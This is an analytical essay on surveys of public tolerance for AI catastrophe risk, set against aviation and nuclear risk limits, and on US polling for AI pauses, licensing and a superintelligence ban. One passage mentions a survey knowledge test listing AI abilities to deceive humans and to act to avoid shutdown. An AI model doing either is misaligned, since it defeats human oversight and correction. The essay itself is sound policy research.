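# Public intolerance of AI catastrophe risk and public support for pauses and regulation

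## What the two kinds of survey question measure

Researchers who study public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) ask about catastrophe in two main ways. Some ask how large a chance of mass death or human extinction people would accept. Others ask whether people favour a particular measure, such as halting the most advanced development or requiring companies to get a licence before they release a system. The chances people say they would accept are close to zero. A majority usually favours restriction, though its size varies with the wording of the question.

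*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that half of the 933 Australians in a 2025 survey would not accept even a 1% chance of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 extra years of life. In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress told more than 1,300 likely US voters about a bill that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% were in favour. Yet the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were US voters' top priorities for that autumn's midterm elections, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), published by the polling company Gallup.

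The three questions measured different things, and the respondents were different people in two countries. This may explain why AI did not rank near the top of the issues people vote on, even though people found a 1% chance of catastrophe too high and wanted a ban.

### Four things a survey can measure

Risk tolerance is the highest probability of a stated harm that a person says is acceptable. In the Australian question about a 1% chance, for example, a person who refuses has a tolerance below 1% for that harm in return for those benefits. The refusal doesn't show how far below, and the person might have answered differently if the benefits had been different. Writers on AI policy also apply the term to whole societies. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) uses it to mean the total risk from AI systems that society will accept.

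Perceived risk is how probable a person thinks the harm is. In an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 33% of Americans thought the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. But "high" doesn't specify a probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may well call that a low risk and still find it far more than they would accept. Only answers given as percentages can be compared directly with the level of risk a person would tolerate.

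Policy support is the share of respondents who favour a measure described in a survey question. Data for Progress asked voters whether they would support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligent programs. Support was 68%, with 25% opposed and 7% taking neither side. Because the question combined two measures, the result does not show how many would support the pause alone.

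Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how much it weighs in a person's political choices. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, tested how readily AI comes to mind by asking 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The question was open-ended, so respondents named AI only if they thought of it themselves. Gallup's question about voting priorities measures political weight.

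Importance ratings resemble salience questions but measure something weaker, because respondents can rate every item highly without choosing between them. In an AP-NORC poll from autumn 2026, about 8 in 10 US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About as many said the same of protecting workers, and most said it of minimising environmental harm and of growing the economy.

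### How low "near-zero" is

Regulators of dangerous industries work with risk limits far below 1%, so refusing to accept a 1% risk is consistent with their standards, even though everyone lives with some risk.

The aviation yardstick comes from *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance for makers of airliners and other large aircraft. *AC 25.1309-1B* defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Each such condition should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight-hour. Engineers calculate the average by dividing the number of failures they expect over the operating lives of all airplanes of the type by the total hours those airplanes will fly. The FAA treats the number as a guideline, so meeting it provides some evidence that a design complies,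 but the FAA may need more.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* converts a limit of one catastrophic event per billion flight-hours into one per 114,155 plane-years, which assumes that the airplane flies continuously. The FAA applies the limit to each failure condition separately, though the paper's wording suggests a limit on all catastrophic accidents combined. An airplane with a hundred such conditions, all at the limit, would have a combined probability of one in ten million per flight-hour. The accident record gives a different quantity, the risk of death on a commercial flight, which Noetel puts at 1 in 30 million.

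Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), uses two lines for each kind of harm. A risk above the upper line is unacceptable, and one below the lower line is "broadly acceptable". ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) gives an upper line of 1 in 10,000 and a lower line of 1 in a million for the yearly risk that an accident at a site kills a given person living outside it. For the yearly risk of an accident that causes 100 or more deaths, the lines are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. Most of these numbers are policy targets with no legal force of their own. The law imposes a separate duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, whatever its level.

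For comparison, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) put the general risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home at about 1 in a million a year, and of dying by lightning at about 1 in 10 million. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) revised the document in 1992, and the nuclear regulator's framework is based on it. HSE also observed that people want the risks others impose on them to be very low compared with the risks they choose. An AI catastrophe would be an imposed risk for almost everyone.

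Regulators set risk limits per hour or per year, whereas estimates of AI catastrophe often cover the period to 2100. Over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, the upper nuclear limit for an accident with 100 or more deaths adds up to about 0.07% per site. For an airplane flying continuously over the same period, the aviation limit for one failure condition adds up to about 0.065%. Both limits concern harms vastly smaller than extinction. Someone who will accept no more than a 0.1% chance of AI catastrophe this century is therefore asking for roughly the limit that these two regulators already apply to a single nuclear site or a single type of aircraft failure.

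AI has no official limit of this kind. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found that companies defined their limits by what a model can do, not by how likely it is to cause a given harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) described this as the most common practice. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set such a limit, and call for a discussion of how much risk society is willing to accept. Surveys of risk tolerance contribute to that discussion.

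### When intolerance implies support for a restriction

Let T be the probability of catastrophe that a person would tolerate, P the probability they think it has now, and P′ the probability they think it would have under some policy. All three must refer to the same harm over the same period. The person's intolerance of risk gives them a reason to support the policy, strong enough that opposition would look inconsistent, if

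P > T, P′ < T, and the person accepts the policy's cost.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes similar distinctions for a whole economy. It separates the probability that AI destroys humanity ("p(doom)") from the highest probability a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster growth, and both from the amount the planner would pay to eliminate the risk.

The table shows four combinations of beliefs that a respondent with T = 0.1% could hold when a pollster asks about a national pause on advanced AI. One leads to support and three lead to opposition.

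| What the respondent believes | P | P′ | Cost | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pause would work at a fair price | 3% | 0.05% | accepted | support |
| Catastrophe is very unlikely anyway | 0.01% | 0.005% | irrelevant | oppose |
| Other countries would carry on | 3% | 3% | irrelevant | oppose |
| The pause would work but cost too much | 3% | 0.05% | refused | oppose |

The respondent who thinks catastrophe very unlikely already puts the risk at a tenth of the level they would tolerate. Some experts give similarly low estimates; *The Economics of p(doom)* lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun beside a scenario at or below 0.01%. Someone with that estimate can hold a strict tolerance of 0.1% and still see no need for a pause.

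The respondent who expects other countries to carry on is worried. Their 3% is about what AI contributed, as of March 2026, to the mean forecast of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 on Metaculus, an online prediction platform whose forecasts *The Economics of p(doom)* cites. But if the work moves abroad, P′ equals P and the pause doesn't reduce the risk. It could even raise the risk if the countries that continue are less careful. The same person might readily support a pause that bound every country, since that would change P′. A poll that doesn't say who would pause therefore leaves respondents to assume their own P′.

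The last row is harder to judge. This respondent believes the pause would cut the risk from 3% to 0.05%, below the 0.1% they said they would tolerate, and still opposes it, perhaps because they want the medical advances or fear for the national economy. They may in fact tolerate 3%, since they gave the 0.1% figure before anyone mentioned the downsides of a pause. I think a tolerance stated without considering those downsides does tell us less than one that takes them into account. But someone can also find a risk intolerable and still accept living under it for a while because removing it would mean giving up too much. Nuclear regulation allows for this. ONR may let a plant run above the unacceptable line if the operator can show that no reasonably practicable way exists to reduce the risk in the short term, and it then requires a plan to bring the risk down.

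Actual poll answers can be hard to assign to one row. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 most Americans thought the US needed to develop AI to be competitive, and to do so faster than China, and that very few wanted to stop AI completely. A respondent who mentions China might mean that a pause would leave the danger unchanged, which is a belief about P′. They might equally mean that a pause would work but that losing the lead would do too much harm, which is a judgement about the pause's downsides. Different evidence would change each of these views.

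The condition also excludes policies that reduce the risk but don't bring it below T. A measure that would cut the risk from 3% to 1% fails the test P′ < T for our respondent, who may still support it because 1% is better than 3%. The Australian survey included a similar trade, a ten-year delay that would lower catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%. Someone with T = 0.1% would find both figures intolerable, so a yes from them shows that they are willing to wait for less risk but reveals little about their tolerance. Intolerance also doesn't determine which policy a person prefers. Someone who thinks mandatory testing would achieve the same P′ as a pause, with fewer drawbacks, has good reason to oppose the pause.

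People may back a pause because they fear for their jobs, so their support does not prove that they find the risk of catastrophe intolerable. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, about twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction.

### Three possible gaps

The distance between what people say about risk and what they want done about it depends on which answer one sets beside their intolerance.

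A gap between intolerance and approval of a policy would consist of people who refuse a small risk but oppose the measure meant to reduce it. Separate polls cannot measure this gap well. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a population refuses a 1% risk and 68% of the same population supports a pause. Between 18% and 50% of the population could then do both, so support for the pause among people who refuse the risk could be anywhere from 36% to 100%. Only a survey that asks the same people both questions, and ideally asks for P and P′ as well, can narrow that range.

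Questions that state how much people would have to give up, whether in years of delay, money or ground lost to a rival country, are the useful evidence on whether those who find the risk intolerable would also accept a policy's downsides. Respondents may accept one of these sacrifices and refuse another, so majority support for a long delay would not show that the same people would accept lower incomes. Such questions can also specify P and P′, as the Australian one did, which removes disagreement about whether the policy works, though respondents may not believe the numbers.

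Approval in a poll is a poor guide to whether people who find the risk intolerable will vote, donate, protest or contact politicians because of it. Someone can want a pause and still choose a candidate based on healthcare. Researchers therefore use rankings of issues, records of behaviour and tests of campaign messages. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a message test with 1,063 respondents, reports that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. One explanation it proposes is that people tend to avoid thinking about death, which would weaken the message even among those who find the risk intolerable. Message tests don't observe political action either, since they compare how people respond to different appeals within a survey.

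## Surveys that ask the same people about tolerable risk and about delay

The Australian survey cited earlier, the 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), asked the same 933 people how much AI risk they would tolerate and how long a delay they would accept to reduce it. Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, reports that 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Half refused the 1% risk, even with the promised climate solution and longer life. When asked about delay, 80% supported postponing advanced AI by 10 years to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay.

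Noetel's January 2026 article doesn't give the exact wording of the questions, the fieldwork dates or a margin of error for these results. It refers readers to a technical report, which the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates to 26 November 2025. For a simple random sample of 933, the margin of error would be about 3 points on a result near 50%, 2.6 points on the 80% and 1.5 points on the 94%, and weighting usually widens these margins somewhat. So "half" could mean slightly more or less than half of Australians, but sampling error can't explain the other two results.

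If 94% wanted aviation-level safety and 80% backed the 10-year delay, at least 74% of the sample did both. Among people who wanted aviation-level safety, between 79% and 85% backed the delay. This overlap doesn't show that their strict standard made them willing to wait. Only about 56 respondents did not ask for aviation-level safety, which is too few to show whether people who are more relaxed about risk are less likely to support a delay.

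The benefit question is a better test because it splits the sample in half. Between 60% and 100% of the people who refused the 1% risk must have backed the 10-year delay, but the same range applies to everyone else in the sample. The totals are therefore compatible with either a strong link between refusing the risk and wanting the delay or no link. A table of the delay answers split by the benefit answers would show which is true.

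### The aviation comparison

The 0.5% risk that would remain after the delay is 150,000 times the 1 in 30 million risk of death on a commercial flight, and the 1% risk in the benefit question is 300,000 times as high. At least 74% of respondents therefore asked for aviation-level safety and also backed a policy that would leave a 0.5% risk. Noetel doesn't say whether the half who did not refuse the 1% risk all accepted it or some were unsure. If they all accepted it, at least 44% of the sample asked for aviation-level safety and also accepted a 1% risk.

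The answers about delay are easy to reconcile with the aviation standard, since a person can prefer a 0.5% risk to a 5% risk without finding either acceptable. Accepting the 1% risk is harder to reconcile with that standard, because respondents could have rejected both the benefits and the risk.

Even so, the ratios of 150,000 and 300,000 compare different kinds of risk. The aviation figure is one passenger's risk on one flight, while the AI figures are the chance of an event that would affect everyone, by 2100 in the forecasts Noetel cites. A passenger would need to take 150,000 flights to run a 0.5% risk of dying in a crash, or five to six flights a day until 2100.

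The table compares a 0.5% risk by 2100 with aviation in three units. The last two rows are based on a catastrophe that kills all 8.2 billion people now alive. If it killed a tenth of them, both ratios would be a tenth as large.

| Unit of comparison | Aviation | AI at 0.5% by 2100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flight against the whole period | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 200 | 150,000 |
| Average deaths per year, worldwide | 150 | about 550,000 | about 3,700 |
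| One person's risk of death by 2100, at ten flights a year | about 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 200 | about 200 |

The third row has the best-matched units for an individual, since both figures cover one life over the same years. But it doesn't account for a catastrophe killing everyone together. The upper British nuclear limit for an accident with 100 or more deaths is a closer comparison. It allows a 0.07% risk per site by 2100, and a 0.5% risk is about seven times that. So even after the delay, AI would pose a risk above the nuclear limit, and for a far larger harm, but the ratio is far below 150,000.

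### What "4,000 times" assumes

According to Noetel, AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying by expert forecasters' estimates and 30,000 times riskier by AI experts' estimates. He reports that forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%. Dividing 2% by 1 in 30 million gives 600,000, so the 4,000 must come from a different comparison.

The article doesn't show the calculation, but its numbers fit a comparison of average deaths per year. Noetel says commercial aviation kills about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000. He also compares the risk from AI to five Dreamliners (large Boeing airliners) crashing every day. With about 330 people on each, those crashes would kill about 600,000 people a year.

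If this is how he calculated it, the figure depends on how many people he assumed a catastrophe would kill. An average of 600,000 deaths a year comes to about 44 million by 2100. A 2% chance of catastrophe produces that average only if the catastrophe kills about 2.2 billion people, or just over a quarter of humanity. The 30,000 figure, if it goes with the 12% estimate, implies about 2.8 billion deaths. Both death tolls are possible for a catastrophe short of extinction. With the same 2% chance, a catastrophe that kills 10 million people would give a ratio of about 18.

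The calculation also treats a 2% chance of 2.2 billion deaths as equivalent to a steady loss of 600,000 people a year. Many people would consider the 2% chance worse, because society can recover from a steady loss. The aviation figure is based on recorded deaths across billions of journeys, while the AI figure is a forecast of something that has never happened. If the forecasters' 2% should have been 0.2%, the 4,000 figure would fall to 400.

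The 0.5% risk left after the delay is a quarter of the forecasters' 2%, so by Noetel's apparent method AI would still be about 1,000 times riskier than flying. The comparison supports his claim that expert estimates of AI risk far exceed an aviation standard, but I wouldn't put much weight on the figure of 4,000.

Respondents who asked for aviation-level safety also may not have had a probability in mind. They may have been thinking of inspections, pilot training and crash investigations. They may also have understood "AI systems" to mean products such as chatbots and self-driving cars. Someone can want every such product to be as safe as an airliner without having decided what chance of human extinction would be acceptable. If many respondents understood the question this way, their answers about delay and benefits don't contradict their answers about safety.

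### Ideals and choices

The aviation question, as Noetel describes it, didn't mention anything people would have to give up for more safety, but the delay and benefit questions did. Perhaps the 94% were stating an ideal, and the answers to the other two questions show what people would choose when more safety means giving something up.

Nearly everyone wanted aviation-level safety, but only half refused a risk 300,000 times higher than that of a single flight when it came with a longer life and a stable climate. Intolerance weakened when taking the risk offered benefits, as we would expect if the 94% were stating only an ideal.

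But if this were only an ideal, people should have abandoned it almost completely, because the offer was extremely generous. For someone who expects to live another 40 years, accepting a 1% risk of immediate death in return for 20 more years raises the expected remaining lifespan to 59.4 years. On years of life alone, the offer would be worth taking at any risk below 33%. The same holds for everyone now alive, since they would all share both the risk and the extra years. This calculation leaves out the value of solving climate change.

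So self-interest doesn't explain why half refused. Some may have cared about future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. Others may have thought that nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's lives, however good the odds. Both reasons would be real intolerance of the risk. But some people may have doubted the offer instead, because they didn't believe AI would deliver the benefits or didn't want to live 20 years longer. The totals don't show how many people had each reason, though a follow-up question asking why they refused could.

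Similarly, if people were weighing safety against waiting, support for a delay should fall as the delay gets longer. It fell from 80% at 10 years to above 50% at 50 years, a drop of less than 30 points for a delay five times as long. A 40-year-old who backs a 50-year delay would be 90 before advanced development resumed, and would probably miss most of what it might bring.

Accepting a 50-year delay suggests a willingness to give up a lot for safety only if the respondent wants advanced AI. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports a text-message survey of 3,543 Australian adults from October 2025, in which 65% thought AI created more problems than it solved. In the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), a report by a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, 46% said the risks outweighed the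 benefits. Someone who thinks AI does more harm than good might welcome a 50-year delay even if it didn't reduce the risk of catastrophe.

People who thought AI created more problems than it solved can't account for all the support for a 10-year delay. If SARA and Roy Morgan describe the same population, at least 15 of the 80 percentage points must have come from the 35% who thought AI solved more problems than it created, which is more than four in ten of that group. For these supporters, a 10-year delay probably was a real sacrifice, and they were prepared to make it. The majority for a 50-year delay is weaker evidence of willingness to make a sacrifice, despite the much longer wait, because it could consist entirely of people who thought AI created more problems than it solved.

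SARA also asked whether government should prioritise managing risks or driving innovation, and 72% chose managing risks. The question forced a choice between two things people value and, as Noetel reports it, gave no probabilities. The result suggests that the large majority for a delay did not depend entirely on the figures of 5% and 0.5%. But managing risks could mean testing and inspection, which need not slow development much, so the result doesn't show that 72% would have backed a delay without those figures.

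The 94% figure seems to reflect mostly an ideal. The benefit question is the best evidence that many people hold to a strict limit when it would mean giving something up. Some respondents made a real trade-off in their answers about delay, but others may have had nothing to lose from a delay.

### What the stated risk reduction can show

The delay question stated the risk with and without the delay, so even people who doubt that a delay would work could say whether it would be worth having if it did. The starting figure of 5% is reasonable, since it falls within the forecasters' range of 2% to 12%. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites a higher estimate from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about one in six, with AI contributing about 10 percentage points. The figure of 0.5% is harder to support, because none of the forecasts that Noetel cites estimates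 the effect of a delay. Whether a delay would cut the risk tenfold depends on which countries observed it and on what safety researchers managed to do with the extra time.

Many Australians also don't share the premise that AI is so dangerous. Only 25% of Roy Morgan's respondents believed that AI presented a risk of human extinction in the next 20 years, up from 20% in 2023. If that holds for SARA's population too, at least 55% of Australians would back the 10-year delay on the stated odds without believing that AI presents that risk. Some of them may expect a catastrophe later than 20 years from now, or one that falls short of extinction. Others may think extinction is possible but too unlikely to count as "a risk". But someone who thinks the real chance is negligible could, without contradicting themselves, back the delay in the survey and oppose it in real life.

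In a Resolve Political Monitor poll of Australian voters, 31% of respondents wanted AI development to slow down and 10% favoured a pause, according to *Người dân Australia gia tăng lo ngại về AI*, a report from Vietnam's national radio broadcaster, VOV. The combined 41% is about half the support that SARA found for a 10-year delay. SARA's question included figures for risk, which may explain the difference, though the two polls also offered people different options. Most of Resolve's respondents were willing to restrict AI in some way, since 81% thought Australia should regulate its development.

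SARA's delay result therefore shows what people would want if they accepted the stated odds. It doesn't show how many would back a delay given their own beliefs, or how small a reduction in risk would be enough for them. Researchers could test the second by asking some respondents about a delay that cuts the risk from 5% to 4%. If support stayed near 80%, the answers would reflect a general wish to slow down more than a judgement about the size of the risk.

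### Other surveys, and other countries

Two other surveys included related pairs of questions, but neither measured the highest chance of an AI catastrophe that people would accept. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed AI experts and US voters in October 2023. Respondents rated the likelihood and impact of 18 risks from advanced AI, then chose whether to pause, slow down, maintain or accelerate development. Their answers link perceived risk to policy support in the same person, which SARA's published totals don't. But respondents rated likelihood on a slider from 0 to 100% with a marker every 20 points, which is far too coarse for measuring a tolerable risk that might be 1% or one in a million.

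*Support for AI Development* (2024) asked people how willing they were in general to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10, and how far they agreed with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence." Each extra point of willingness to take risks was associated with a 0.203-point increase in support (95% confidence interval 0.189 to 0.218), or about two points across the whole risk scale. People who avoid risks thus tend to support AI development less, as one would expect if risk tolerance shapes policy views. This evidence is only indirect, because willingness to take risks also varies with age and sex, which may affect views of AI for other reasons, and because someone who enjoys risky sports or investments may still reject a risk to all of humanity.

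SARA is therefore the closest test of the question, but it covers only Australia. Australians may find a delay unusually easy to accept. The companies that build the most advanced systems are mainly American and Chinese, so Australia would lose few AI development jobs and no lead over a rival in a delay. Americans have more to lose on both counts, and pollsters often ask them about competition with China. To find out how much the Australian result depends on Australia having less to lose, researchers would need to ask Americans SARA's delay question, with and without a statement that China would observe the delay too.

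## Polls on pauses, bans, licensing and testing rules

SARA's delay question specified how much the delay would reduce the risk. American polls on AI policy usually describe a measure without giving odds, so respondents have to guess how much it would help. Majorities favour almost every restriction, from testing rules to a ban on superintelligence, when the alternative is no restriction. But when polls also offer a milder rule, most people choose it over a ban.

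Several of the polls' sponsors want tighter control of AI. The Future of Life Institute, which published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), led a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. The AI Policy Institute, which published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), is a think tank concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Data for Progress, which conducted the September 2026 poll on a pause and a superintelligence ban, polls mainly for progressive causes.

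Other pollsters have no such stake, or a less obvious one. The survey company Verasight paid for its own poll on a pause, *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), and published two broader surveys the next year, *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) and the *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey that the research firm Public First ran for Politico. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Bryson Gillette, the public affairs firm that also ran the Future of Life survey.

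The table lists measures roughly from mildest to strictest. All the polls are American. A dash means that the headline results omit the figure or that the poll didn't offer that answer.

| Measure | Poll | For | Against | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Significant" (57%) or "some" (34%) regulation of AI | Verasight, April 2026, 2,840 registered voters | 91% | 9% | – |
| More regulation than the government provides now | Quinnipiac University, March 2026, adults | 74% | 13% | 13% |
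| Independent review before release | Verasight, June 2026, 1,690 adults | 89% | 12% | – |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | AI Policy Institute, June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| Federal power to block a system that poses a risk | Verasight, June 2026, 1,690 adults | 81% | 19% | – |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, against a light touch | AI Policy Institute, June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | 68% | 20% | 12% |
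| Rules like those for pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025, 2,000 adults | about 73% | – | – |
| "Slow, heavily regulated" development | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025, 2,000 adults | 73% | 12% | – |
| Immediate pause until proven safe | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025, 2,000 adults | 64% | – | – |
| Temporary pause until stronger regulations are in place | Verasight, summer 2025, 1,509 adults | 67% | 16% | 17% |
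| Pause to reduce risks, against continuing | Politico in The Blaze, September 2026, 2,064 adults | 48% | 31% | 22% |
| Ban on more powerful systems until research proves them safe, against no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| The same ban, against mandatory standards | AI Policy Institute, June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence | Data for Progress in Common Dreams, September 2026, over 1,300 likely voters | 68% | 25% | 7% |
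| No superintelligent AI built by companies | Bryson Gillette in Mousicos, September 2026, 1,000 registered voters | 58% | – | – |
| Superhuman AI never developed | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025, 2,000 adults | 30% | – | – |

### Regulation in general

In April 2026, Verasight asked voters how heavily the government should regulate several industries (*91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated*, 2026). Fifty-seven percent wanted significant regulation of AI, second to pharmaceuticals (61%) and ahead of airlines (47%), stock trading (44%) and social media (28%).

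Fewer than half of these American voters wanted significant regulation of the airline industry, which is surprising given that 94% of Australians in SARA wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. The American voters may think flying is already safe and take its many rules for granted. If so, the 57% figure for AI partly reflects a feeling that nobody is in charge of it yet, and is a poor measure of how safe people want it to be.

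AI also stands out less when pollsters ask whether to regulate at all. Verasight found that 91% of respondents wanted at least some regulation of AI, the same share as for pharmaceuticals, compared with 84% for stock trading and 75% for social media. "Some" regulation could mean just a labelling rule, so the 91% does not show support for measures that would slow development.

### Testing, blocking and licensing

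A testing rule might only require a company to run tests and publish the results. A regulator with the power to block releases can stop one, but only after finding a danger. Under licensing, a company cannot release a system until an authority approves it.

Support falls only a little as the rules get stricter. In Verasight's June 2026 poll, 89% of respondents supported independent review and 81% supported a federal power to block. In a survey by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 71% of likely voters supported mandatory testing and 65% supported a formal review process before release. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a compilation by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, cites a January 2025 AI Policy Institute poll on licensing, in which 73% backed safety standards together with mandatory approval by a government board before release.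 Some of them may have wanted the standards and had no view about the board.

Most of the gap between Verasight's 89% support for review and the think tank's 71% support for testing comes from undecided respondents, who had no "unsure" option in Verasight's poll. Among the voters in the think tank's poll who took a side, about 85% were in favour.

A third question about testing got less support than either of the other two. The AI Policy Institute (2026) told voters that government experts had been testing the most advanced models with the companies' cooperation, and that the tests would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. It then gave supporters' arguments for the tests. Of the voters polled, 59% were in favour and 23% were against. Listing frightening uses evidently doesn't guarantee high support. The question's focus on national security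 and on an existing arrangement with the companies may have put some people off.

### Pausing until a condition is met

The Future of Life survey ran online from 29 September to 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents rated each approach separately, from strong support to strong opposition, so the same person could support both heavy regulation and a pause. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, and an immediate pause had 64%.

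A second question in the same survey also produced 64%, which is easy to confuse with the first result. It was about superhuman AI, defined as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. The 64% combines the 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it with the roughly 34% who would wait for scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable. For "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals, 17% said never and 40% would wait. Only 5% wanted either technology as quickly as possible.

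Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) prints the descriptions that respondents read before answering. They read that proponents expected enormous benefits from superhuman AI, that critics warned of extreme risks, and that many AI researchers expected the step from expert-level to superhuman AI to take perhaps months or even weeks. The descriptions didn't mention researchers who disagree. When respondents then rated reasons for and against development, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 66% called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. If the questions came in the order in which the firm reports them, respondents had just considered extinction when they rated the pause.

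The survey gives mixed evidence on whether people who know less about AI are more likely to support restricting it. Among those who scored high on a test of knowledge about AI's current abilities, 72% wanted superhuman AI delayed or never built, against 49% of low scorers. But the abilities on the test included deceiving humans and acting to avoid being shut down. People who already thought AI dangerous would tend to get those questions right, so part of the link comes from the choice of questions. Self-rated experts were more permissive than most respondents, with 46% supporting unrestricted development.

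Verasight's poll on a pause, run from 30 July to 4 August 2025, used much less preamble. Its question began "Some experts have proposed a temporary pause" and applied the pause to systems that can outperform humans at most tasks. Among respondents, 67% supported the pause, including 36% who strongly supported it, and 5% strongly opposed it.

Politico's 48% is the outlier. The share who were unsure explains only part of the gap. Among people who took a side, 61% wanted a pause, compared with 80% in Verasight's poll and 73% for the bill. Politico's sample also included people who don't vote. At most 16% of either side's 2024 voters were unsure, so everyone else must have been unsure more often to bring the overall figure to 22%. But even among voters on the left, only 58% chose a pause, compared with 72% of Democrats in the Data for Progress poll.

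The question's wording is a better explanation for the low figure than events are. As The Blaze describes it, the choice was between pausing AI development to reduce risks and letting it continue. The pause had no end condition and wasn't limited to the most powerful systems, so a respondent could have taken it to include the chatbot they use at work. Events ought to have raised support for a pause, because Public First did its fieldwork from 13 to 15 September 2026, just after current and former Anthropic employees had warned publicly that AI could kill everyone and the company's chief executive had called for a slower pace.

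### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, the bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules. It would also direct the US to seek international agreements against building superintelligence anywhere.

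Data for Progress published its poll six days later. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans. The 9-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is small for a bill from two of the most left-wing members of Congress, and smaller than the 14-point gap between left and right in Politico's poll.

As Common Dreams describes it, the question covered the pause and the ban but not the search for international agreements. Leaving that out could have lowered support among voters who expect other countries to carry on.

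Voters had to accept or reject both measures together, which could have raised or lowered support. Mousicos reports a lower figure for superintelligence alone from the end of the same month, when 58% opposed companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The 68% may also overstate support for a permanent ban. Only 30% in the Future of Life survey wanted superhuman AI never developed, because that survey let people choose to wait for proof of safety. Many of the 68% might have chosen to wait too if they had been given that option.

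Party loyalties could reduce support once voters connect the bill with Sanders. Verasight's June 2026 survey included an experiment with another of his proposals, which would make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. Support was 69% in the half of the sample told that "a Senator" had proposed it, and 64% in the half told that Sanders had. With about 840 people in each group, chance could produce a five-point gap, so the experiment rules out a collapse in support but doesn't show that his name reduces it. Among Republicans, 59% were in favour when the question didn't name him.

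### When a milder rule is on offer

The largest drop in the table comes from the AI Policy Institute survey. The ban in that survey would apply to systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, so it is effectively a conditional pause. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% of voters chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over standards. They make up two-thirds of the ban's apparent supporters. They used the ban to reject unregulated AI, which is also the think tank's interpretation. Its questions on local data centres showed a similar pattern. A ban on them had 57% support when the alternative was data centres without AI rules, and 38% when the alternative was data centres with guardrails.

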